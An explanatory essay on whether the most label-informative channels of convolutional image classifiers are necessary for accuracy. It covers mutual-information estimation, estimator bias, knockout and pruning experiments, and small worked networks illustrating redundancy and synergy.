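# Are the most label-informative channels of a convolutional network necessary? Knockouts, shuffles and perturbations at inference time

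## Channels, label information and what it means to be necessary

A convolutional neural network is a program most often used to assign images to categories. It takes an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which applies many small filters to the previous layer's output. It then gives a score to every label on a fixed list (dog, truck, church and so on), and the label with the highest score is its answer. Training adjusts the numbers inside the filters, called weights, until the scores match a large set of labelled examples. Inference means using the trained network without changing its weights. The output of one filter is called a channel, and in a trained network some channels carry a lot of information about an image's label while many others carry very little.

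*Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information* (Issitt, Merino et al., January 2026) reports that label information gathers in a small subset of channels and that those channels are "functionally necessary" for accuracy. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau et al., May 2026) reports that a channel's relevance to the task is a less reliable guide to whether it can be removed than its replaceability by other channels in the same layer. The paper measures relevance by what the channel reveals about the margin by which the correct class wins.

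### One image on its way through the network

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of pixel values, for red, green and blue. A typical filter in the first layer covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in all three grids, so it has 27 weights. At each patch, the network multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. The sums, one per position, form a two-dimensional map called a channel, with high values where the picture resembles the filter's pattern.

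Filters in later layers work the same way, but their inputs are channels instead of colours. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018) defines a filter as a three-dimensional block of weights whose depth equals the number of input channels. Each filter therefore takes input from every channel of the previous layer, so disturbing one channel can disturb all the channels of the next layer. VGG-16, a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers that many of these experiments use, has 64 channels in its first layers and 512 in its last.

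Two operations usually follow the convolution. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using its average and spread from training, then applies a learned scale and shift. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. For example, if a channel's map has four positions that hold −1, 0.5, 2 and −0.3 after batch normalisation, they hold 0, 0.5, 2 and 0 after ReLU.

ResNets, the other common family of networks here, also have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output, channel by channel. So if a channel is set to zero inside the block, the same channel after the addition still holds the value from the skip connection.

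After the last convolution a ResNet applies global average pooling, which reduces each map to its mean. The four numbers above become 0.625. The picture is by now a list with one number per channel, and the classifier multiplies each number by a weight for each label and adds up. If this channel's weight for "dog" is 0.8, it contributes 0.5 to the dog score. (VGG-16 ends in larger fully connected layers, but they do the same job.)

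### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about a quantity before looking at anything else. For a label $Y$ whose values have probabilities $p(y)$ it is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\ln p(y).$$

Information is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2. Two equally common labels have an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, which equals one bit. Ten equally common labels have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.303 nats.

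Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that disappears, on average, once one knows a second quantity. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, give the two standard ways of writing it, here with $C$ for a channel's activation:

$$I(C;Y) = \sum_{c,y} p(c,y)\,\ln\frac{p(c,y)}{p(c)\,p(y)} = H(Y) - H(Y\mid C).$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two quantities are independent. Take a hundred images, half of dogs and half of trucks, and sort them by whether a channel's average activation is high or low:

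| | Dog | Truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel high | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Channel low | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If channel and label were independent, each of the four inner cells would hold 25 images. Each of the two cells with 40 images contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25), or 0.188, and each of the two cells with 10 contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25), or −0.092. The four contributions sum to 0.193 nats. The other formula gives the same result, since the label's entropy is 0.693 and the entropy that remains once the channel is known is 0.500. Accuracy is easy to confuse with the share of uncertainty removed. Someone who guessed the label from this channel alone would be right 80% of the time, although the channel removes only about 28% of the uncertainty about the label.

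According to the data processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information, information about the label cannot increase from one stage of a computation to the next if each stage depends only on the one before. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby apply this to the successive layers of a network. The inequality holds for whole layers, but a single late channel can easily be more informative than any single early one, because it combines information from many early channels. If an intervention removes all label information from a layer, later layers cannot recover it unless a skip connection bypasses that layer. But when the intervention removes the information from only one channel, other channels in that layer may still hold it, so the theorem gives no reason to expect any loss.

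### Correlated, decodable, used, indispensable

The 0.193 nats in the table show that the channel is correlated with the label, in the broad sense that includes nonlinear relations. The calculation doesn't involve any later layer, so the result is not evidence about the rest of the network.

A label is decodable from a channel, or a group of channels, if a small separate classifier, called a probe, can learn to predict the label from it. When a channel is reduced to a single number per image, decodability is nearly the same as correlation with the label, provided the probe is flexible enough. A linear probe would miss a channel that responds at medium strength to dogs and at both extremes to trucks. For groups the two differ, because a probe can predict the label accurately from many channels that are each only weakly correlated with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review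 of methods for studying the internals of networks, warns that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies its target, as word frequency accompanies part of speech, and that later layers may never use the property the probe found.

The network uses a channel if changing the channel's activation changes the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example in which a network receives three digits and has three hidden units. The first unit computes the sum of the first two digits, the second computes the sum of all three, and the third copies the last digit. Their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. For the input 3, 4, 2, the hidden units hold 7, 9 and 2, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit would recover the sum of the first two digits perfectly, but overwriting that unit with any other number would leave the output unchanged.

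Trained networks show the same gap between decodability and effect on the answer, in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, worked with a vision transformer, an image network that cuts a picture into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each. They fine-tuned it to count black shapes, then copied tokens from one picture's run into another's. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping those tokens left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers the probes did poorly, yet copying a token from a two-object picture into the run for a one-object picture could change the answer from 1 to 2. This is one network on an artificial task, and tokens are not channels, but it shows that activations can affect the answer even when probes decode them poorly.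 In language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also found that many of the features a probe weighted heavily were readouts that did not drive the behaviour.

A channel may be dispensable even if the network uses it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to experiments on language models, describes backup components that do little until the component they duplicate is disabled. In one case the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so removing the original component revealed only about 30% of its contribution.

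### Necessity and sufficiency

Heimersheim and Nanda separate activations that are necessary to maintain a behaviour from activations that are sufficient to restore it, and point out that neither property implies the other. For sets, *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) calls a group of components necessary if disabling the group lowers performance, and sufficient if performance survives when the group stays and everything else goes. The definitions carry over to channels. Let $C$ be all the channels of a layer, and let $A(S)$ be the network's accuracy when only the channels in $S$ are intact. Then

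$$\text{necessity}(S) = A(C) - A(C\setminus S), \qquad \text{sufficiency}(S) = \frac{A(S)}{A(C)}.$$

A single channel is just a set with one member.

Suppose a network reaches 80% accuracy on ten equally common classes, and either of two duplicate channels is enough to maintain that accuracy (a logical OR). Removing one does not change accuracy, so each channel is sufficient and has a necessity of zero. Removing both reduces accuracy to chance, 10%, so the pair has a necessity of 70 points. If the network instead needs both channels together (a logical AND), removing either one reduces accuracy to 10%, so each has a necessity of 70 points and neither is sufficient. Removing channels one at a time therefore identifies both channels in the AND case but neither in the OR case.

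Both properties come in degrees. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and disabled the 20 units of its first hidden layer in turn. Disabling the most important unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while disabling another lowered it by 1.4. They also disabled units in pairs, and some pairs lowered accuracy by more than the sum of the two single losses. For one pair, more than half of the images of the digit 6 were misclassified only when both units were disabled. Necessity can also depend on the class. Disabling one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7.

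A yes-or-no verdict therefore leaves out most of the result. It also needs a comparison, since removing any forty channels will probably do some harm. Experimenters usually use a size-matched control, removing the same number of channels chosen at random or from the bottom of the ranking.

### Frozen weights and retrained weights

In the January study, a channel or set of channels is functionally necessary if disrupting it lowers the network's accuracy while the weights stay frozen and everything else is left in place. This tests whether the network depends on the channel, which is a weaker condition than depending on information that only that channel holds.

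*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a layer stores the same quantity $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the next layer reads only the first copy. Setting that copy to zero makes the task fail, although a fresh probe could still read $y$ from the second. Small trained sequence models showed a similar effect on a task of tracking the depth of nested brackets. Deleting the direction that a probe had found reduced task accuracy by close to a third, but a probe refitted to the altered activations did as well as before. Jiang concludes that such a deletion cannot show whether the model needed the information. Deleting a channel can still show that the network, as it is wired, relies on that channel.

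Retraining can change how a network uses its channels. Pruning means removing channels to make a network smaller and faster. Engineers normally fine-tune the network afterwards, training it further so that the remaining weights adjust. In the two-number example, the next layer could learn to use the second copy.

Fine-tuning after removal can hide most of the difference between a good choice of channels and a random one. Mittal and colleagues pruned VGG-16 on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes, where the full network was 69% accurate. After they removed a quarter, half and three quarters of the filters and fine-tuned the network, random removal left accuracies of 65.0%, 56.9% and 41.5%. The best ranking they tried, by the summed size of each filter's weights, gave 66.7%, 59.3% and 43.6%. Random removal did slightly better than ranking by the entropy of a channel's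 average activation, a measure that ignores the labels. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from either of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the five highest scores. One epoch of retraining (a single pass through the training images) brought it back to within a point of its original value. When repeated rounds had removed about 80% of a layer's filters, the retrained network was still within four points.

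Results after fine-tuning also depend on how long the network is fine-tuned. In *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022), extending fine-tuning from 25 to 100 epochs lowered the error of a pruned ResNet-50 by another 0.75 points. The effect is far bigger when fine-tuning is very short. Safaai and colleagues removed half the channels of a ResNet-50 by weight size and measured 8.1% accuracy after 50 batches of training images and 22.5% after 200.

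If removing a channel does no harm with frozen weights, the pruned network is already as good as the original and needs no retraining. If removal does great harm, retraining may or may not repair it, and we can't tell which from the frozen test. Issitt and colleagues ran their knockouts, in which they set channels to zero, at inference only. Safaai and colleagues disabled single channels with no fine-tuning, and also pruned whole networks with up to five epochs of fine-tuning, capped at 200 batches. Only their single-channel experiments are the same kind of test as the January knockouts, though Issitt and colleagues removed sets of channels rather than one.

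## Measuring how much a channel says about the label

Issitt and colleagues ranked the channels in each layer by label information and used the ranking to choose which to knock out. Any error in the ranking carries over to the knockouts, and the ranking depends on several choices about how to reduce a channel's maps to one number.

### From maps to a number

The procedure for one channel goes like this:

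1. Run every validation image (an image held back from training) through the network and average the channel's map. This gives one number per image.
2. Divide the range of those numbers into $B=20$ bins of equal width, and replace each number with its bin.
3. Count the images in each combination of bin and label. With $K=10$ classes the table has 200 cells.
4. Put the counts into the formula for mutual information.

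If $n_{cy}$ of the $N$ images fall into bin $c$ and have label $y$, and $n_c$ and $n_y$ are the totals for that bin and that label, the estimate is

$$\hat I(C;Y)=\sum_{c,y}\frac{n_{cy}}{N}\,\ln\frac{N\,n_{cy}}{n_c\,n_y}.$$

Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate, because observed proportions take the place of the true probabilities.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, used the same formula with two bins instead of twenty. Their networks were fully connected, so each unit gave a single number per image without averaging over a map. For ReLU units they put the threshold at zero, so the measurement records only whether the unit was active. They found that finer bins hardly changed the ranking of units within a layer, or the damage from removing units in that order.

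That doesn't settle the question for convolutional channels. After ReLU, the average of a 14-by-14 map is zero only if all 196 positions are zero, so a threshold at zero would put nearly every image in the "active" bin. A one-bit measurement of an averaged channel needs a different threshold, and the result will depend on the threshold chosen.

### What averaging and binning discard

An average cannot distinguish a strong response in one place from a weak response everywhere. For example, the maps (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both average 0.5. If every dog image produced the first map and every truck image the second, the map would identify the label perfectly, but its average would give no information about the label.

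The average contains at most as much true label information as the map, by the data processing inequality. How much the lost information matters depends on the layer. The classifier at the end of a ResNet receives only the averages, so it cannot use the discarded detail either. In earlier layers, the next convolution receives the whole map and can use the positions.

A channel's average also depends on whether it is taken before or after ReLU. The earlier example map averages 0.625 after ReLU but 0.3 before it, and the difference varies from image to image. Issitt and colleagues recorded VGG-16's channels after ReLU, whereas Safaai and colleagues recorded theirs before batch normalisation and ReLU.

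Binning discards detail too. Suppose a channel responds at medium strength to most dogs and at either extreme to most trucks:

| | Lowest bin | Second bin | Third bin | Highest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Truck | 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

With four bins, the estimate is 0.193 nats. Merging the lower two into one bin and the upper two into another leaves 25 dogs and 25 trucks in each, so the estimate falls to zero.

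Twenty bins would normally avoid this, but equal-width bins are sensitive to outliers. Suppose the bins run from the lowest observed value to the highest, and one image has an average of 5 while all the others lie between 0 and 0.5. Each bin is then 0.25 wide, and every image but one lands in the bottom two bins. The histogram separates those images only by whether their average is above or below 0.25, which is an arbitrary threshold.

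### The ceiling on label information

Label information is the amount by which knowing a channel's binned value reduces the label's entropy, so it cannot exceed that entropy. For ten equally common classes, this limit is ln 10, or 2.303 nats. Label information also cannot exceed ln $B$, where $B$ is the number of bins. With 20 bins, this second limit is 2.996 nats, which is above the first and so has no effect, but with two bins it is only 0.693 nats.

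A perfect detector for a single class falls far short of either ceiling. A channel that is active for every dog and nothing else carries 0.325 nats about ten equally common labels, or 14% of their entropy. A channel active for exactly five of the ten classes carries 0.693 nats. With a hundred classes, the perfect single-class detector carries only 0.056 nats. Ranking channels by label information therefore favours those that split the classes evenly, and this bias grows with the number of classes.

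Amjad and colleagues therefore also computed Kullback–Leibler selectivity. For each class, they measured how far the distribution of a unit's activation on that class diverges from its distribution over all images, and they kept the largest divergence. The perfect dog detector scores 2.303 nats. Mutual information is the average of the same divergences, weighted by how common each class is, so it cannot exceed the selectivity. They found a single bit too coarse in only one case, a network with sigmoid units (whose outputs lie between 0 and 1) trained on pictures of clothing, where the rise in selectivity towards the second hidden layer appeared only with two or three bits.

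### Why information about the input has no such ceiling

Issitt and colleagues also estimate $I(X;C)$, the information a channel's activation $C$ retains about the input image $X$. In a deterministic network, the image fixes the activation exactly, so $I(X;C)$ equals the entropy of $C$. For an activation that varies continuously, that entropy is infinite, because every further decimal place adds more.

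A histogram still gives a finite number, but that number depends on the bin width. Halving the width adds about 0.693 nats if the activations are spread smoothly, and twenty bins give at most 2.996 nats for any network. Label information doesn't have this problem, because its true value approaches a fixed limit below 2.303 nats as the bins get finer.

Safaai and colleagues get a finite figure for the input by assuming some noise. Their score for what they call input capture is

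$$\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{s}{\sigma_0^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the variance that the filter's weights produce from its inputs and $\sigma_0^2$ is the assumed noise variance. They set the noise in each layer to the median value of $s$, so the median channel scores ½ ln 2, or 0.347 nats, in every layer by construction. For this reason they use the score mainly to rank channels within a layer, and do not treat it as a literal quantity of information.

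### Finite samples push the estimate up

Even when a channel is unrelated to the label, some bins will by chance hold a few more dogs than expected. The plug-in formula counts these differences as information. The resulting errors cannot cancel out across channels because the estimate is never negative.

The size of the error follows from a standard approximation. The plug-in entropy of a variable with $m$ possible values is too low by about $(m-1)/2N$. Mutual information is $H(C)+H(Y)-H(C,Y)$, and the joint table has $BK$ cells, so the estimate is too high by about

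$$\frac{(BK-1)-(B-1)-(K-1)}{2N}=\frac{(B-1)(K-1)}{2N}.$$

Issitt and colleagues ran all their experiments on Imagenette2, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with its standard split. According to TensorFlow, the full-size version has 9,469 training images and 3,925 validation images, a split of roughly 70% to 30% that the dataset adopted with version 2 in December 2019.

With 20 bins, 10 classes and 3,925 images, the bias is 171/7,850, or 0.022 nats per channel. This is small for a channel with 0.2 nats, but every channel has it, so over a layer of 512 channels it adds up to about 11 nats, nearly five times the label's entropy. The two-bin version is much less biased. Amjad and colleagues had 12,000 validation images for digits and clothing and 10,000 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), which gives a bias of about 0.0004 nats per unit.

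The bias of 0.022 is close to a worst case, because it assumes that images can fall into all 200 cells. If a channel's averages occupy only 8 of the 20 bins, the bias is 63/7,850, or 0.008 nats, which adds up to 4.1 nats over 512 such channels. The bias is lower still if some cells stay empty because the channel separates the classes well. It therefore varies between channels, and subtracting the same number from every channel's estimate would not correct it.

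A simple way to measure the estimate's bias is to shuffle the labels among the images and estimate again. Shuffling breaks any real relation between the channel and the label but keeps the same bins and sample size, so the remaining information is roughly the bias. Safaai and colleagues ran such a permutation check on their own score, which uses a different formula, and the measured task information fell fifty-fold.

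The formula that Issitt and colleagues use has no correction term. They analysed robustness to bin count and sample size, and they interpret their values only relative to one another. This works for differences between channels, because a constant error cancels in the subtraction, but not for shares of a total.

### How unequally a layer divides its information

Issitt and colleagues describe concentration using each channel's share of the layer's label information, $p_c=m_c/\sum_j m_j$, where $m_c$ is the channel's label information and the sum runs over the layer's $M$ channels. They then summarise the inequality of the shares in three ways.

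The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, is

$$G=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(2i-M-1)\,p_{(i)},$$

with the shares in ascending order. It is 0 when all channels have equal shares and $1-1/M$ when one channel has everything. The top-$k$% share is the information mass of the most informative $k$% of channels. Normalised entropy is the entropy of the shares divided by its maximum,

$$H_{\text{norm}}=-\frac{1}{\ln M}\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c,$$

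and it runs the other way, from 1 for equal shares to 0 for a single channel with everything. For four channels with shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the Gini coefficient is (−0.3 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 1.8)/4, or 0.40. The top-25% share is 60% and the normalised entropy is 0.79.

In both VGG-16 and ResNet-18, Issitt and colleagues found higher Gini coefficients and top-$k$% shares in trained networks than in randomly initialised ones, most clearly in the deeper layers. In later layers, the median channel was also more informative in trained networks than in random ones, so training seems to have made typical channels more informative as well as the best ones.

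The result for normalised entropy is less clear, because the paper's main text reports a modest decrease with training while the corresponding figure's caption describes it as stable. It is also somewhat unclear which networks these are. The methods section describes training from scratch on Imagenette2, but captions to the comparisons with random networks use "pretrained" or "ImageNet-trained".

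Higher Gini coefficients alone don't establish Issitt and colleagues' conclusion that a small subset of units carries "nearly all" of the dependence on the label. If 51 of 512 channels held all the label information in a layer, its normalised entropy could be at most 0.63, a large drop from the value near 1 expected when channels have almost equal shares. A modest decrease, or none, suggests much milder concentration, unless the bias has hidden a larger drop.

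### What the bias does to concentration

The bias could in fact hide a lot. Suppose 51 of a layer's 512 channels carry 0.2 nats each and the other 461 carry 0.01. Adding 0.022 nats to every channel changes the three measures as follows:

| | Gini | Top-10% share | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.59 | 69% | 0.84 |
| With the bias | 0.34 | 44% | 0.94 |

The effect on the Gini coefficient has a simple form. If the channels' true average is $\mu$ and the estimator adds a constant $b$ to each, the differences between channels stay the same while the average grows, so

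$$G_{\text{measured}}=G_{\text{true}}\cdot\frac{\mu}{\mu+b}.$$

In the more extreme case, where the 461 weaker channels carry no information about the label, the bias would raise the normalised entropy from 0.63 to 0.91.

A constant bias can't have created the concentration in the trained networks, and the true concentration may well be stronger than the measured one. The bias is a bigger problem for the comparison with random networks, because it lowers a layer's measured Gini coefficient more when the layer contains less real information. For example, if a random layer had the same true coefficient as the trained layer, 0.59, but a tenth of the information in every channel, its measured coefficient would be about 0.07, or slightly more because sampling noise adds some inequality. The trained layer's measured coefficient is 0.34, so the two layers would appear to differ widely even though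 their true coefficients are the same.

Whether this happened in the January study depends on how many bins the random networks' channels filled and how much real information they had. It probably does not explain all of the reported increase in Gini coefficient, since the trained networks also had more very informative channels in absolute terms, which a near-constant bias does not produce. But some of the increase may come from the estimator, and comparing each layer with its own label-shuffled version would show how much.

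### Two estimators, two rankings

When choosing which channels to knock out, their ranking by estimated label information matters more than the estimates themselves. A bias that is the same for every channel does not change the ranking, but using a different estimator may.

Safaai and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, which they trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. Their target was the margin, meaning the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Their main estimator treats the averaged activation and the margin as jointly Gaussian (bell-shaped, with a straight-line relation), in which case the mutual information depends only on their correlation $\rho$:

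$$I=-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2).$$

A correlation of 0.3 gives 0.047 nats and a correlation of 0.6 gives 0.223. This estimate needs no bins and has very little bias, but it detects only linear relations. For the dog-and-truck channel above, with dogs coded 0 and trucks coded 1, it would give zero.

The alternative was a nearest-neighbour estimator known as KSG, after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. It plots each image as a point, with the activation on one axis and the target on the other, and finds the distance to the point's $k$-th nearest neighbour. Then it counts how many images lie within that distance on each axis separately. When the activation and the target depend on each other, whatever the shape of the relation, images that are close on one axis tend to be close on the other, so the counts are low and the estimate is high.

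The two estimators produced nearly unrelated rankings of the channels by informativeness. The mean correlation between the rankings was 0.099 for ResNet-18, 0.015 for VGG-16 and 0.103 for MobileNetV2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

We can't tell from these numbers which ranking is better. The Gaussian formula may miss curved relations that the nearest-neighbour method picks up, or most channels may carry so little information about the margin that sampling noise scrambles the nearest-neighbour ranking. Safaai and colleagues treat the Gaussian score as a scalable proxy and don't claim that estimators agree channel by channel. This limits their main result somewhat, because the relevance they found to be a poor guide to removability in the pruning experiments was mostly relevance as measured by the Gaussian score.

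Issitt and colleagues acknowledge that estimators often disagree in scale and occasionally in trend, so they use one estimator throughout. This makes their layers and networks easier to compare, but a different estimator might rank different channels highest. The CIFAR-100 result is a good reason to check this, though it doesn't show that a histogram ranking of label information is equally fragile, because both the target and the estimators were different.

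Sample size affects the results too. Safaai and colleagues grouped channels by their scores using 5,000 images, then repeated the grouping with fewer images and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Agreement with the 5,000-image grouping was 0.295 with 100 images and only 0.363 with 2,000. They say stability saturates well before 5,000 images, but that is hard to see in these figures. Part of the instability may come from the grouping algorithm rather than the scores.

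More elaborate estimators mainly help with groups of channels. Binning three channels together at 20 bins each produces 8,000 cells, more than twice the number of Imagenette2 validation images. A small neural network can be trained to estimate the mutual information instead, but it can overfit and indicate dependence that isn't there. The advice as of 2025 is to look for dependence in a compressed, low-dimensional version of the data, use held-out data to decide when to stop training, and test the method on synthetic data whose true mutual information is known. For one averaged channel and ten labels, a histogram with a shuffled-label baseline is probably adequate.

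### Information about which target?

Safaai and colleagues also kept the Gaussian estimator and changed the target. Besides the margin they used the correct class's raw score (its logit), the negative of the training loss, and the label itself, coded as one class against the rest. They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of channel pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

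| | Margin | Logit | Negative loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 0.230 | 0.137 | 0.053 |
| Logit | | 1 | 0.039 | 0.032 |
| Negative loss | | | 1 | 0.003 |

A tau of 0.230 means about 62% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For the margin and the label, the share is about 53%. Replacing the correct class with the class the network predicted made almost no difference, with a tau of 0.990 for the margin and 0.994 for the logit.

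Margin and label unsurprisingly give different rankings. A channel that responds to clear, well-lit objects of any kind may track the margin closely, because such images are easy to classify, yet carry no information about the class. A dog detector is informative about the label but tracks the margin only weakly if dogs are about as easy to classify as everything else.

This matters for comparing the two 2026 studies because the January ranking uses the label and the May ranking uses the margin. Judging by the tau of 0.053, the two rankings could be almost unrelated, so the papers may be making claims about largely different sets of channels. For every target tested in the May study, however, the rank correlation between input capture and information about the target stayed between 0.019 and 0.095.

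## When information and necessity come apart

A few networks small enough to compute by hand show how widely a channel's label information can differ from the damage from knocking it out.

For each network, half the images have label 0 and half have label 1, so the label's entropy is 0.693 nats and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Each channel produces one number per image. Later layers combine these numbers into a single logit, and the network outputs 1 if the logit is positive and 0 otherwise.

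### Two identical channels

Let channels $C_1$ and $C_2$ both equal the label, and let the logit be $C_1+C_2-0.5$. The logit is 1.5 for label 1 and −0.5 for label 0, so every answer is right. Zeroing $C_1$ changes the logits to 0.5 and −0.5, and every answer is still right. Zeroing both channels makes the logit −0.5 for every image, so the network always answers 0 and accuracy is 50%.

Each of the two channels carries 0.693 nats of label information, the maximum possible here, yet neither is necessary on its own. Amjad and colleagues use a similar pair to show how a ranking by label information can mislead. They also saw signs of such duplication in a 500-unit layer of their trained CIFAR-10 network. They had to remove about 250 of the most informative units to destroy classification, although 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy.

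The result depends on the readout, which is how later layers turn the channels into an answer. If the logit is instead $C_1+C_2-1.5$, the intact network gives the same answers as before, but zeroing either channel makes every logit negative, and accuracy falls to 50%. The two versions have identical activations, labels and answers when intact, so no statistic computed from these can show which version has the dispensable channels. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, make the general point that different mechanisms can produce the same probability distribution.

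### A label that needs both channels

Now let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the label be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when the two differ. No weighted sum of the channels can compute this, so the network needs one more ReLU unit:

$$\text{logit}=C_1+C_2-2\,\text{ReLU}(C_1+C_2-1)-0.5.$$

| $C_1$ | $C_2$ | Label | Logit | Logit with $C_1$ zeroed |
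|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Half the images have label 1 whether $C_1$ is 0 or 1, so $C_1$ alone carries 0 nats of information about the label. The same is true of $C_2$. But zeroing $C_1$ makes the last two rows wrong, which leaves 50% accuracy, and zeroing $C_2$ also leaves 50%. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, call this kind of information encrypted, because removing any one channel in the set loses all of it.

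This is a problem for experiments that use the lowest-ranked channels as a control, since the control set could contain the very channels the network needs. Amjad and colleagues suspected something similar in the first hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network, where removing units by rank did about as much damage as removing them at random. The units varied a lot between images, but each had little label information. Amjad and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation but did not measure it.

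### An informative channel that the network ignores

Suppose $C_1$ agrees with the label on 90% of the images of each class, while another channel, $C_3$, always equals the label. The logit is $C_1+0\cdot C_3-0.5$, so the network predicts the value of $C_1$ and is 90% accurate.

$C_3$ carries 0.693 nats of label information and $C_1$ carries 0.368, so $C_3$ ranks first. Zeroing $C_3$ changes nothing because its outgoing weight is zero, whereas zeroing $C_1$ reduces accuracy to 50%, so ranking the two by necessity would reverse their order.

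Exact zeros are probably rare in an unpruned network, but a small weight is enough. With a weight of 0.1 on $C_3$, the logits move by at most 0.1, which is too little to change any answer. Hintze and Adami also consider inert units, which copy a unit that the network uses but pass nothing on themselves. They think such units are unlikely in their small networks but may be more common in networks with many layers or feedback.

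### A constant channel

Finally, let $C_1$ equal the label, let $C_4$ be 5 for every image, and let the logit be $C_1+C_4-5.5$. The logit is 0.5 for label 1 and −0.5 for label 0. A constant has no entropy, so $C_4$ carries no information. Zeroing it changes the logits to −4.5 and −5.5, so the network always predicts 0 and accuracy falls to 50%. Replacing $C_4$ with its mean or shuffling it between images changes nothing, because every image still gets a 5.

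Here $C_4$ only cancels most of the −5.5. Deleting the channel and changing −5.5 to −0.5 would leave the network's output unchanged. Hintze and Adami describe the same problem for a unit that is always at 1.0. Forcing it to 1.0 has no effect, but forcing it to −1.0 might have a large one. In their own knockouts they set units to zero, as the closest thing to removing them.

A real channel is unlikely to be this constant. But after ReLU, any channel that is ever active has a positive average, and the weights and biases of later layers have adapted to that average during training. A knockout removes both the average and the variation between images.

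### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced a way to describe how several variables share information about a target, which they called partial information decomposition. With two channels and a label, it has four parts. Redundant information $R$ is available from either channel. Unique information, $U_1$ or $U_2$, is available from only one of them. Synergistic information $S$ is available only from the two together. The parts satisfy

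$$I(C_1;Y)=R+U_1,\qquad I(C_2;Y)=R+U_2,$$
$$I(C_1,C_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S.$$

As Yu, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory*, point out, this gives three measurements for four unknowns, so in general the measurements do not determine the parts. In the four small networks they do, provided that no part can be negative. For the XOR pair, for example, $R+U_1$ and $R+U_2$ are both zero, so all three of these parts are zero and the whole 0.693 nats must be synergy. The same reasoning gives:

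| Network | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical channels | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Ignored channel | 0.368 | 0.325, all in $C_3$ | 0 |
| Constant channel | 0 | 0.693, all in $C_1$ | 0 |

The decomposition explains why label information fails in the network with identical channels and in the XOR network. Single-channel values count redundant information once for each channel and leave out synergy. The decomposition doesn't explain the other two failures. In the network with the ignored channel, the only unique information belongs to $C_3$, which has no effect on the answer, and the constant channel has no part in the decomposition.

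### The dispute over redundancy

Most cases need a definition of redundancy to fix the four parts. Williams and Beer proposed one that works label by label. For each label, they take the information each channel provides about that label and keep the smallest value. They then average over the labels:

$$R_{\min}=\sum_y p(y)\,\min_i\,\sum_c p(c\mid y)\,\ln\frac{p(y\mid c)}{p(y)},$$

where $c$ runs over the values of channel $C_i$. The inner sum is the same divergence that Amjad and colleagues maximised over classes to get their selectivity measure.

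The standard objection uses two independent channels and a target that copies both. Suppose the labels are red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, all equally common, and one channel detects colour and the other shape. Each channel provides 0.693 nats about every label, so $R_{\min}$ is 0.693. The equations then give no unique information and 0.693 nats of synergy, yet neither channel can replace the other. If the network reads colour from one channel and shape from the other, zeroing the colour channel produces the same colour reading for every object, and half the answers are wrong. It seems more natural to say that each channel has 0.693 nats of unique information, with no redundancy or synergy, and this satisfies the equations equally well.

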